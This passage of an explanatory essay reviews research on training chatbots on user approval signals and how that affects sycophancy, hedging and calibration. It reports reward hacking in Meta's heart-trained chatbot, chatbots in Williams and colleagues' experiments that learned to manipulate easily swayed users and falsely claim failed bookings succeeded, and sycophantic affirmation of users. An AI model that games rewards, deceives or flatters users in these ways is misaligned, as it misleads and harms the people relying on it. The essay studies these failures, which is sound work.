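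Medicare removed the pain questions from its survey in response to complaints, but OpenAI kept using feedback from users. It promised to test for sycophancy and to block releases over problems such as hallucination (making things up), even when A/B tests look good. Until then, it had used its hallucination tests mainly to track progress. OpenAI also still had a commercial reason to please users. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told staff that GPT-5 was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

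### Hearts as a reward at Meta

Meta has published much more detailed results. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes work on its Meta AI chatbot, where users can press and hold a message to add a heart. Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages get one.

The team chose hearts partly because they were the reaction most strongly linked to people still using the chatbot in their second week. Users who gave hearts to a share of first-day messages 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of staying, compared with 5% for thumbs-ups. People who enjoy the chatbot probably both give more hearts and come back more often, so this does not show that earning a heart makes anyone stay.

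The researchers then trained a small language model to predict whether a message would get a heart. They used a million examples, a tenth of them with hearts, and labeled every message without a heart as negative. A correct answer that someone used without reacting therefore had the same label as a useless one. The model's average score still correlated at 0.95 with the actual change in hearts across ten earlier versions of the chatbot.

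Han and colleagues trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts. The other rewards, for helpfulness and safety, came from reward models trained on annotators' judgements and had weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The team tested the versions on randomly assigned users, with at least a million prompts per version.

| Measure | No heart reward | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
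|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million messages | about 1,000 | about 1,097 | about 1,280 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7% at the lower weight and by 28% at the higher one. The larger gain is very unlikely to be due to chance. The smaller one is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 7 to 187 extra hearts per million messages.

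The helpfulness reward model used the standard loss, so the 0.25-point fall in helpfulness implies that annotators would prefer the original chatbot's answer to the most heart-trained one's about 56% of the time. This is a noticeable but moderate decline. The evidence on safety is weaker, because violations did not increase with the heart weight and the researchers gave no margin of error. Han and colleagues say their method raises hearts while maintaining helpfulness and safety, which is generous given these figures, though they also discuss the trade-offs openly.

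The predictor sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals. Users seldom react warmly to a refusal, so the training data contained few hearts for justified ones. Filtering out such examples barely helped, and the team relied on the safety reward to counteract the bias. Patients at the family medicine clinic also rated visits lower after refusals. Neither their ratings nor the hearts distinguish a justified refusal from an unhelpful one.

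### "Bye! Sending Love!"

Training also made the chatbot say goodbye more often. Users often gave a heart to the last message of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one, and the predictor learned this association. When one user greeted the chatbot, it replied that it had been nice chatting and wished the user a wonderful day. Another user typed gibberish and got repeated goodbyes.

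This is reward hacking, or raising the measured reward without improving what it was meant to measure. Good conversations lead to both farewells and heart reactions, but adding a farewell does not make a conversation good.

But farewells can explain only a small part of the extra hearts. At the higher weight, an additional 2% or so of the chatbot's messages contained "bye". If each of those messages was twice as likely as average to get a heart, total hearts would rise by about 2%, far less than the 28% the team measured.

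A warmer tone probably accounts for much of the rest. Heart-trained versions were more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, although their messages were about the same length. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Users may have liked the friendlier chatbot, in which case many of the extra hearts reflect real approval.

But tone can affect accuracy. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that training for warmth made wrong answers more likely, especially when users stated a belief of their own. Han's team did not test whether heart training had the same effect. They found that the heart predictor was poor at telling factual from non-factual messages, and concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style. This is unsurprising, since people who ask a question often can't tell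 whether the answer is right. The team noticed that users gave hearts to factual answers they perceived as correct.

### Why thumbs-ups make a poor target

Another team at Meta decided against training directly on predicted reactions. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team wanted more people to chat, and to chat more. The main reward came from trained annotators who compared replies. The team also built models to predict five user reactions, including hearts, thumbs-ups and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes.

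Predicted thumbs-ups largely agreed with the annotator-based reward model about which versions were better. But the team found four biases that a chatbot could exploit if it were trained directly on predicted thumbs-ups.

The timing of feedback can bias a chatbot against clarifying questions, because users often skip the thumbs-up when it asks one and then give a thumbs-up to the concrete answer that follows. For example, a clarifying question might never get a thumbs-up but lead to an answer that gets one 30% of the time, while an immediate guess at what the user meant gets one 10% of the time. The user is better off with the question, but a predictor that scores one message at a time will score the question at 0% and the guess at 10%. Nie and colleagues found that their thumbs-up predictors favoured verbose answers over clarifying questions.

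This bias is the most relevant to calibration because an adviser who doesn't yet know enough should often ask questions, and a chatbot that has learned not to ask will answer as if it already understood. Han's heart-trained versions also ended their messages with about half as many questions. Many of those were probably routine offers such as "How can I help you further?", so the drop does not show that the chatbot had stopped seeking information it needed.

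Thumbs-ups, like hearts, tend to come at the end of a conversation, when people exchange thanks and good wishes. A model that predicts these reactions can learn to reward the pleasantries instead of the help that preceded them. Nie and colleagues write that this reproduces ChatGPT's sycophancy problem, although OpenAI did not mention the ends of conversations when it explained its update.

Reactions also vary with the type of conversation. If romantic role-play gets a higher proportion of positive reactions than image requests do, a model can predict reactions fairly well from the type of conversation alone. It can also use the user's mood earlier in the conversation, since someone who has been delighted for ten messages will probably approve of the eleventh, even if it is poor. Predictions based on these cues may be accurate but are little help in deciding which of two possible replies is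 better.

The team instead used predicted thumbs-ups and continued chats as additional scores in rejection sampling, where a model writes several replies to a real user's message, a scoring system ranks them, and the developer trains the next version on the top reply if it scores high enough. This limits how far the chatbot can exploit a bias, because the predictions can only affect the choice among replies that a model already produces.

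Rejection sampling is only a partial safeguard. Han's team also selected the best of four replies at each step, but they repeated this for about 10,000 steps with predicted hearts as an explicit goal, and the chatbot learned to overuse farewells. How often developers repeat the selection and how much weight they give the clicks may matter more than the method. Nie and colleagues did not report comparing characters trained with and without the thumbs-up scores, so the benefit of using the scores in this limited way is unknown.

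The team had earlier over-optimised their twelfth version. On conversations from ordinary users, the reward model scored its replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual range. On internal conversations, it did so only 43.7% of the time. Engagement did not improve, and emoji use rose sharply. The team then decided to keep such win rates below 65%. The reward model in this case was based on paid annotators' ratings, so a chatbot can exploit their preferences too.

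Correcting the reward model may not be enough either. When the team hid emojis from it, the average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the chatbot copied the style of earlier messages in the conversation. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a method that predicts several user behaviours over different periods instead of one reaction. This can help developers identify a hack and penalise the behaviour behind it.

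### Users who are easily swayed

The Meta results are mostly averages, which could hide harm to a small group of users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on ratings could produce such harm. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small model with ordinary safety training, on ratings from another language model that played the users.

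In one setting, users told a chatbot acting as a therapist about a temptation such as drug use. Some users, whose backgrounds implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, gave high ratings to replies that encouraged the habit. The others, whose backgrounds implied that they could make their own decisions, preferred sound advice. When only 2% of users were easily swayed, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving the other 98% appropriate advice, because it could get the highest total rating only by treating the two groups differently. It learned to do this even without being told that anyone was gullible.

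Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not detect the change, since the model scored the same as before training. Adding safety examples improved similar models' scores on such tests but removed little of the harmful behaviour. A company that responds to a sycophancy problem by adding a general test, as OpenAI did, could therefore still miss behaviour that only a few users trigger.

Another setting is more relevant to false confidence. Users asked the chatbot to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that only the chatbot could see. Users rated it poorly when it admitted the error, so it learned to say the booking had succeeded. Like many patients, the users gave their ratings before they could find out the truth, so the ratings rewarded a confident false statement over an honest report of failure.

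Williams and colleagues then used another language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. The chatbot stopped lying about bookings, but it learned to talk users out of making them, for instance by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather. Like lying, this let the chatbot avoid admitting failure, but it was harder to recognise as harmful.

These experiments show what training on such ratings can do, but not how often real people give them. The researchers chose which simulated users would reward bad advice, and they acknowledged that one of their four settings was unrealistic. They also used small models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. The 2% figure is not obviously too high. Hill and Valentino-DeVries cite studies suggesting that 5% to 15% of people may be prone to delusional thinking, although such people would not necessarily give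 high ratings to a chatbot that agreed with them.

### How little these cases measure calibration

Together, these cases are good evidence that training on user approval can make chatbots more flattering and more compliant. They provide very little evidence about calibration, because none of the teams measured how often a chatbot was right when it sounded sure. Reward models trained on paid raters' choices give lower scores to hedged answers, but nobody has published a similar test of a model that predicts thumbs-ups or hearts.

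Han's team checked calibration only for the predictor of heart reactions. A chatbot trained with a well-calibrated predictor could still be badly overconfident about facts.

Nie's team tracked accuracy but not how confident their chatbot sounded. Their seventh version scored 50.5% on a difficult mathematics test, compared with 68.0% for the Llama model it was based on. If it sounded as sure as the Llama model, it had become more overconfident. Public reactions can't have caused the drop in accuracy, though, because this version came before the characters' public release.

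Thumbs-up ratings of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, are a more direct hint that users approve of false confidence. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain, Douglas and Duvenaud used an AI classifier to find conversations in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. In a sample of over 500,000 rated interactions, users gave a thumbs-up to these conversations more often than to others.

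In a separate sample of unrated conversations, the researchers looked at how Claude might distort beliefs. The most common way was agreeing too readily with the user, followed by what they call false precision. This means giving specific answers about things nobody could know, most often what someone else was thinking or feeling. False precision is overconfidence about unresolved questions, but the researchers did not report separate ratings for conversations that contained it, so users may have been approving of the agreement instead.

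The ratings also depended on whether users had noticed a problem. Conversations in which a user seemed to have adopted a false belief still got more thumbs-ups than average. Those in which a user had been harmed by acting on Claude's advice or judgement got far fewer, often because the user had already expressed regret.

Anthropic's reward model did not simply reproduce these preferences. The researchers generated 32 replies to each of 360 test prompts and selected the ones the model scored highest. This did not substantially change the share of replies that could distort users' judgement. The result suggests that a company can collect approving clicks without training its chatbot to seek them, though the reward model did not discourage potentially distorting replies either.

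In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) rewarded the model Qwen3-8B for agreeing with wrong answers, with a bonus for language that sounded certain. On 1,000 multiple-choice questions, the model's expected calibration error rose from 9.7 to 10.3 percentage points. A difference that small could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38), so despite the paper's title, the experiment did not show that this training worsened calibration.

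The result isn't strong evidence that such training is harmless either. The training was brief, and Sahoo notes that the model often corrected the planted wrong answers before training, which may have limited the effect. The reward came from fixed rules rather than users, and it included a small bonus for hedging. The training rewarded wording that sounded certain, but Sahoo measured confidence from the probabilities the model assigned to the four answer choices.

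## How users rate and rely on chatbots that express uncertainty

The companies that trained chatbots on thumbs-up and heart ratings did not report how users react when an answer expresses uncertainty. Other researchers have studied this by showing people the same answer with and without a hedge, a method similar to the one used with the doctor films.

These experiments measure three outcomes that are easy to confuse. Approval is how much users like an answer or want to use the chatbot again. Reliance is how much they believe the answer and act on it. Accuracy is how often the users' own final answers are right. Users may rely less on a hedged answer without liking it less.

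### "I'm not sure, but" in medical answers

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave 404 Americans eight yes-or-no medical questions that most lay people could not answer unaided. Three groups saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on four. In one group, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". In another, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The third group saw no hedges, and a fourth group had no AI. Everyone could search the web.

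| Outcome | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desire to use the system (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |
| Confidence in its answers (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Agreement with its answers | 81% | 75% | 78% | 58% |
| Users' own accuracy | 64% | 73% | 68% | 74% |

First-person hedges made people less keen to use the system and less inclined to agree with it, but more accurate. Desire to use the system, the measure closest to approval, fell by about a third of a standard deviation, or 8.5% of the scale's length. The doctor's penalties in the heart-murmur film were of a similar size, so users of the AI system disliked admitted doubt about as much, even though the hedges helped them.

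People wanted to use the version with impersonal hedges slightly more than the one without hedges, though the difference could be due to chance. The hedges still had an effect, because people who saw this version agreed with 71% of the hedged answers and 85% of the others.

First-person hedges seem to have made people warier of the AI overall. When the AI was wrong and did not hedge, people in the first-person group got the answer right 44% of the time, compared with 33% in the other two AI groups. Participants' own explanations support this, with about 21% of those who saw first-person hedges attributing the doubt to the AI's limitations, compared with 7% of those who saw impersonal ones. This resembles the sports experiments, where people rated advisers lower for being unsure but not for giving uncertain advice.

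Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so a hedge gave no information about whether the answer was wrong. The hedges improved accuracy because the AI was wrong half the time and people who looked things up for themselves did better. With a more accurate AI, the same hedges could lower accuracy.

A rough calculation shows where the balance lies. In the impersonal group, hedging a wrong answer raised users' accuracy by 15.2 percentage points, and hedging a right one lowered it by 11.7. If the AI is right with probability a, a randomly placed hedge changes users' accuracy by

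15.2(1 − a) − 11.7a

Random hedging would make users less accurate if the chatbot is right more than about 57% of the time, or more than about 74% of the time for first-person hedges. These estimates come from an exploratory analysis of only eight questions, so the exact thresholds are uncertain, but a chatbot that is usually right needs to choose which answers to hedge.

### How much doubt the wording conveys

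Wording also made a large difference in Zhou and colleagues' reliance test with a fictional AI called Marvin. Average reliance on hedged answers was low, but people relied on "It's most likely" 84% of the time, almost as often as on a plain statement. They relied on "I'm pretty sure it's" 52% of the time and on "I'm not sure, maybe it's" only 4%. Because the test had only 25 people, the order of the middle phrases is unreliable, but the gap between "most likely" and "I'm not sure" is reliable.

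Parents also preferred wording like "most likely" from doctors. An adviser may lose little by using it, because people hardly treat it as a warning. That reaction is appropriate when the answer is 85% likely to be right, but "most likely" can also describe an answer with a 55% chance of being right.

In *Confronting verbalized uncertainty* (2025), Xu, Song and Lee compared low, medium and high expressed uncertainty. Their 156 participants played Codenames, a word-guessing game, with simulated chatbot advice. Medium uncertainty gave the best results for trust, satisfaction and performance. This is unusually direct evidence that expressing some doubt can raise approval.

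In Xu and colleagues' study, medium uncertainty produced the best results regardless of how accurate the advice was. If users are most satisfied with the same moderate tone at every level of accuracy, training on their satisfaction would teach a chatbot to sound moderately unsure about everything. It would be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. They recommend putting accuracy first, especially on difficult tasks.

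A moderate tone can also be more persuasive. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) asked 304 Americans to rate how strongly they believed each of 12 factual claims and 12 opinions, from 0% to 100%, before and after reading an AI response. The responses varied in supporting detail and expressed low, medium or high confidence, using hedges such as "might" or definite words such as "clearly".

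Wu and colleagues found that detailed responses with medium confidence changed beliefs most. Highly confident responses also shifted people's beliefs but were less effective at getting them to change sides, so sounding certain is not always the most persuasive approach for a chatbot. The study measured persuasion, which is a form of reliance, and does not show which responses people liked. Persuasion is also not a benefit in itself, since a detailed, moderately confident answer can be wrong.

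People sometimes moved away from the AI's position, more often when it expressed low confidence. In many of these cases, they had misunderstood what that position was. A heavily hedged answer can therefore fail because the reader can't tell what it recommends.

The effect of a hedge also depends on the language. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) prompted three models to include expressions of certainty or doubt in answers to about 7,500 exam questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. When GPT-4o expressed near certainty, it was wrong about 15% of the time on average, with rates of 11% in English and 18% in Mandarin. For the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, the average was 49%.

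GPT-4o hedged much more in Japanese, where 59% of its expressions of confidence were weak. This may not protect Japanese users, because bilingual people deciding whether to rely on an answer to a trivia question or look it up were more likely to ignore a hedge in Japanese than its English translation. Japanese speakers hedge more in ordinary conversation, so a hedge may be less informative to them. English speakers could also come to ignore hedges if chatbots hedged routinely, although this experiment did not test that.

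Users disagree about what confidence percentages mean, even though numbers seem more precise than words. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight Americans about confidence labels on chatbot answers. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate. One assumed that high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked its answer, so there was no need to check it again. A percentage is less ambiguous when it refers to an event, as in the sports forecasts.

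### Hedges on the wrong answers

The benefit of a hedge depends heavily on whether it appears where the AI is likely to be wrong. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tested this with recordings of a puzzle task. A person described a piece to an AI, which chose one and placed it on a board that the person couldn't see. The AI chose correctly only 36% of the time. 210 British adults took the person's place and decided whether to accept each move or intervene, for instance by asking the AI to check.

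Some participants saw the AI's original messages, which were often vague. Others also saw a precise description of the piece it had placed, with or without hedges. In one hedged version, the researchers used the correct answers to put hedges on about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. In the other, hedges appeared when the AI's own estimates were very uncertain. The last column below combines the two acceptance rates into the share of moves participants handled correctly, by accepting a right move or questioning a wrong one.

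| What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | Handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% | 43% |
| Precise description | 79% | 57% | 56% |
| Description, with hedges only on wrong moves | 74% | 36% | 67% |
| Description, with hedges based on the AI's own doubt | 60% | 50% | 54% |
| Original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% | 68% |

People given well-placed hedges did about as well as those who could see the board. With hedges based on the AI's own doubt, people did no better than with the description alone. About 69% of the moves with these hedges were wrong, compared with 64% of all moves, so a hedge was a very weak sign that a move was wrong. The hedges did the most harm when the move was right, lowering acceptance from 87% to 49%.

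The participants couldn't tell the two kinds of hedge apart. On average, they rated the AI's apparent confidence at 58 out of 100 for one kind and 57 for the other. Someone rating a single answer has the same problem, because a justified hedge and a needless one can look identical. Ratings can therefore reward or penalise the amount of hedging, but they reward well-placed hedges only if users find out which answers were correct.

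In the medical search experiment, the group shown first-person hedges was more accurate than the group shown none, so Poelitz and colleagues are not quite right to cite it as evidence that hedging does not improve accuracy. But within each hedged group, people were about equally accurate on hedged and unhedged answers, as one would expect from hedges placed at random.

More detailed signals of uncertainty do not necessarily solve the problem, and they can increase trust in the system that displays them. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared signals attached to individual words, to the relations between parts of an answer, and to the answer as a whole. Word-level signals made people agree with the AI more but did not make them better at detecting its errors. Relation-level signals led people to click fewer links and search the web less, apparently because they relied on the AI's stated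 uncertainty instead of checking.

### Whether high stakes make doubt more welcome

Users say that knowing when a chatbot is unsure matters most when the stakes are high. Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American chatbot users, and 79% considered it important to know when a chatbot was not confident about health or medical advice, compared with 59% for everyday information and 42% for role-play and entertainment.

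One experiment found no sign that people are more forgiving of doubt in medical answers than in other answers. Each of 5,151 Americans saw one screenshot of a chatbot giving a right or wrong answer to a question about caring for a snake plant, a simple physics calculation or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Most versions indicated high or low confidence, using a label, a percentage or a sentence about what other sources said.

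People rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 out of 5 and low-confidence answers at 3.62. The difference is small, about a sixth of a standard deviation, and did not vary detectably between topics. People were more sceptical of the medical answers, whether they were labelled high or low confidence. General impressions of the chatbot were also somewhat better when it showed high confidence. These impressions are closer to a measure of approval than the accuracy ratings are, because people can rate an answer as less accurate without disapproving of it.

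Nobody in this experiment was about to take the drug, and participants in the medical search experiment were not asking about their own symptoms. The studies compare medical topics with other topics, but they don't compare high personal stakes with low ones. A frightened patient might value a candid answer more or want more reassurance.

On a contested subject, users can trust an uncertain chatbot less and still talk to it for longer. Chen, Zhang and Cao had 547 people discuss genetically modified technology with a chatbot that expressed either high or low uncertainty (*Dual Effects of Uncertainty Expression in Human-Computer Interaction*, 2025, in Chinese). High uncertainty reduced trust in both the information and its source, and made the technology's risks seem larger and its benefits smaller. But conversations with the more uncertain chatbot were longer and had more turns.

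Chen, Zhang and Cao interpret the longer conversations as a sign that uncertainty encouraged people to seek more information. People may also have kept asking because they hadn't received a usable answer. In either case, rewarding trust in training would discourage uncertain answers, while rewarding longer conversations would encourage them. Neither measure shows whether the level of uncertainty the chatbot expressed was justified.

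### When users learn the answer

Participants in the experiment by Warren and colleagues rated the screenshots before learning whether the chatbot was right, and they could barely tell. They rated right answers 3.78 out of 5 for accuracy and wrong ones 3.63, a gap no larger than the one between high-confidence and low-confidence answers.

Once people learned whether an answer was right, its correctness affected their trust far more than anything else. Among people who had seen some indication of confidence, trust rose by an average of 0.45 points if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong. Across the whole experiment, trust in right and wrong answers now differed by 1.9 standard deviations. The small differences between types of label, such as a percentage or a chat bubble, were no longer detectable.

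It is less clear whether users punish a confident mistake more than a hedged one. Averaged across right and wrong answers, trust fell by 0.57 points after high-confidence answers and 0.41 after low-confidence ones. Warren and colleagues conclude that cautious labels may be safer, because an error breaks the expectation that a confident label creates. But users trusted high-confidence answers more to begin with, so the larger fall may have left trust no lower than if the chatbot had hedged.

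If learning the truth only removes the extra trust that users give a confident chatbot, overstating confidence leaves the chatbot no less trusted than hedging would, and more trusted whenever users don't find out. For honesty to be rewarded, users would have to end up trusting a chatbot less when it was confidently wrong than when it was hesitantly wrong. Some of the eight people interviewed expected to react that way, and one said that a confident mistake would probably make them stop using AI. But they were reacting to an imagined error, and the experiment reported changes in trust without directly comparing the final levels.

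Outside an experiment, users don't automatically learn the correct answer. In the survey, almost 95% of the 1,000 respondents said they verified chatbot answers some of the time, but only 1.4% said they always did. The ratings people gave before learning the correct answer are therefore the better model of most user feedback.

### Why people prefer advice that serves them worse

Research on sycophancy provides the clearest evidence that approval can reward worse advice. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

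The models supported the user in 51% of Reddit posts where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and they endorsed 47% of harmful, deceptive or otherwise problematic actions. On general requests for advice, they affirmed users 48% more than human advisers did, according to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*. The headline figure appears to be the average of these three numbers, which would make it a gap in percentage points. It can't be an ordinary ratio for the Reddit posts, because the researchers chose only posts where the human verdict was against the writer, so the human rate of support was zero.

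The team then tested how such answers affect people in three experiments with 2,405 participants. An earlier version of the paper by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gives detailed results for two of these experiments, with 1,604 participants. In one, people imagined themselves in a written dilemma and read a response that either affirmed or challenged what they had done. In the other, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight rounds. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were with the affirming chatbot, on scales from 1 to 7.

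| Outcome | Written dilemma | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.46 |
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −0.49 |

Participants also trusted the affirming chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. They therefore approved more of the chatbot that benefited them less, at least in the written dilemmas, where other people had judged the user to be wrong. In the real conflicts, nobody had independently judged who was at fault, so some of the people who became less willing to apologise may not have owed an apology.

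Scientific American reports that the comparison chatbot in the written experiment was told to be critical of the user but polite, so the gap in approval may reflect a dislike of criticism as well as a liking for affirmation. A chatbot that took neither side might have scored between the two, or higher than both.

Cheng and colleagues' experiments show miscalibration in chatbot users. People became surer that they were right after talking with an affirming chatbot, even though the conversation gave them no new evidence about the other person's side. The affirming chatbots also mentioned the other person less often. The experiments do not measure a penalty for hedging, because the researchers did not vary how certain the chatbots sounded.

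An adviser who has heard only one side of a quarrel has good reason to be unsure who is to blame. Researchers could not have shown participants the correct answer after collecting their ratings. People who get a drug dose or a physics problem wrong can look up the answer, but someone who never apologises to a friend may never learn whether the chatbot's advice was bad.

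## What the medical evidence predicts for unresolved questions

Someone who asks a chatbot who was to blame for a quarrel will usually rate the answer without ever learning whether it was right. Many other questions also have no established answer when the user asks them. Ratings of answers to these unresolved questions can't reflect correctness, so they can depend more on how the user reacts to confidence, doubt and agreement.

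### Open, contested and undecided questions

A question is open if it has a definite answer that nobody has found. One example is P versus NP, the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis with a proof verified in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The hypothesis held that the time needed to solve a certain logic puzzle must grow exponentially with the puzzle's size. 许 (2026), in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, describes the refutation as an important step towards settling P versus NP. But Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, pointed out that it does not establish that P equals NP. A method whose running time grows more slowly than exponentially can still be far too slow to count as quick.

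Lists of open questions now go out of date within months. According to *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations* (2026), AI disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture in May 2026, proved the cycle double cover conjecture in July and disproved the Jacobian conjecture later that month. A chatbot could correctly say in June that nobody knew whether the Jacobian conjecture was true, but the same statement was wrong by August. Saying that nobody knows the answer to a question is a factual claim, so a chatbot needs recent information to make it.

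Experts can also have good reason to lean one way on an open question. Mathematicians widely believed the unit-distance conjecture before AI disproved it. A chatbot that called it "unproved but probably true" in April would have described the state of knowledge fairly. The conjecture turned out to be false, but even well-calibrated claims made with 90% confidence are wrong one time in ten.

A question is contested when experts have examined the evidence and disagree. For example, later analyses have not settled whether unnecessary care or hidden illness explains the extra deaths in the 2012 satisfaction study. An honest answer would describe both explanations and how well the evidence supports each.

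Other questions, such as who will win the 2028 American presidential election, have no answer yet because the event has not happened. The best reply is a probability, and these questions have the advantage that everyone will eventually learn the answer.

Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, distinguish questions that nobody can answer from those that only the chatbot can't answer. They test the second kind, such as questions about events after the chatbot's training data end. "I don't know" is a good reply to these because the user can look elsewhere, but it is misleading for P versus NP because it suggests that a better-informed adviser would know.

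### Ratings without an answer key

When a question has a known answer, some raters will notice a confident mistake. Suppose that a hedge costs an answer d points, and that a plain answer loses c more points than a hedged one if it turns out to be wrong. If the chance of error is w, hedging gets the better average rating when

w × c > d

With d = 1 and c = 4, hedging is the better strategy whenever the chance of error is above 25%. This incentive is crude, but it rewards a chatbot for hedging the answers most likely to be wrong.

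On an unresolved question, nobody can tell at the time of rating that a verdict is wrong, so c is zero. A hedged verdict then gets a lower rating than an unhedged one, however large w is. A chatbot with a 5% chance of being wrong and one with a 50% chance would both get their best ratings by leaving out the hedge.

This overstates the problem for famous open questions. A rater who knows that P versus NP is unsolved can mark down a chatbot that claims to know the answer and accept "nobody has proved it either way" as correct. The pressure towards false confidence should therefore be strongest on questions that few raters know are unresolved, such as a minor conjecture or an obscure dispute about a drug.

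### How a small penalty grows in training

Even a small average penalty can have a large effect in training. In the standard form of RLHF, the developer looks for the model with the highest value of

average of [ r(y) − β × ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) ]

Here r(y) is the reward for answer y, π₀(y) is the probability that the original model gives that answer, and π(y) is the probability after training. The number β sets how close the trained model must stay to the original.

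At the best solution, moving a little probability from one answer to another cannot raise the total. This requires r(y) − β × ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) to have the same value, C, for every answer. Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp((r(y) − C)/β)

The trained model therefore weights each answer by exp(r/β), and C only makes the probabilities add up to 1. If a plain answer scores d points higher than a hedged one, training multiplies the odds of choosing the hedged answer over the plain one by exp(−d/β).

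If the two answers start out equally likely and d is 1, the odds of the hedged answer fall from 1 to 0.37 at β = 1, a probability of 27%. At β = 0.5 they fall to 0.14, a probability of 12%. The table also includes a much smaller gap of 0.18 points, which corresponds to the raters' mild dislike of hedges in the data Zhou and colleagues examined.

| Hedged share before training | Penalty for hedging | After training, β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
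|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 point | 27% | 12% | under 0.01% |
| 50% | 0.18 points | 46% | 41% | 14% |
| 90% | 1 point | 77% | 55% | 0.04% |
| 90% | 0.18 points | 88% | 86% | 60% |

A chatbot that almost always hedges on a question before approval training keeps much more of its hedging than one that hedges less often. This is another reason to expect hedging to persist more on famous open problems than on obscure ones, since the original model will have been trained on many texts that describe the famous ones as unsolved.

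Repeated training compounds the effect, even if each round looks cautious on its own. If a developer trains a model at β = 1 and then uses the result as the starting point for another round with the same rewards, the hedged share falls from 50% to 27% after the first round and to 12% after the second. A third round would leave about 5%.

The calculation assumes that training runs to completion and that nothing else in the reward favours the hedge. It also takes the penalty as given. Fein and colleagues measured a penalty for hedging in reward models, but on questions with known answers. Reward models may score "nobody knows" differently when it is true.

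### What holds doctors back

Doctors face a much weaker version of this pressure, because patient ratings usually affect only a small part of a hospital's income or a doctor's pay. Doctors can also lose their licences, they are trained in what colleagues consider acceptable, and their patients come back when a diagnosis turns out to be wrong.

Chen's study of Yelp ratings is consistent with such restraints. Spending on tests rose slightly after a doctor's first rating, but spending on opioids, which are riskier for both patient and doctor, did not detectably change.

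A chatbot has no licence or career to lose, and its only restraints are those its developer builds in, such as a high β, competing rewards for accuracy, and tests before release. If these fail, the same fault reaches every user at once, as it did with OpenAI's GPT-4o update. A doctor who starts overstating diagnoses affects only his own patients, who can still compare him with other doctors.

Evidence that ratings barely change medical practice is little reassurance about a chatbot that a company optimises directly for approval. How patients react to advice is therefore a better guide to chatbots than how doctors respond to ratings.

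### Three predictions

The medical record suggests three effects of training chatbots on approval:

- Plain statements that nobody knows the answer should become less common. Patients rated the doctor in the heart-murmur film lower when he admitted doubt and left it unresolved. If such statements became more common after training on preferences, that would count against the prediction.
- On contested questions, verdicts should follow the user's leaning, since patients gave lower ratings to doctors who refused what they wanted. The prediction fails if the verdict stays the same when only the user's stated opinion changes.
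- Implicit hedges such as "most likely" should outlast explicit ones such as "I'm not sure", because parents preferred them from doctors. The prediction fails if both decline at the same rate.

The evidence for the first prediction is the weakest. British viewers did not rate a doctor lower for explaining the doubt, and people in the sports experiments accepted uncertain advice from a confident adviser. "Nobody knows yet, and here is why" attributes the uncertainty to the world rather than to the adviser, so users may not penalise it at all. A reward model that has learned to mark down any wording that resembles doubt could still penalise it.

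### Do chatbots still admit that nobody knows?

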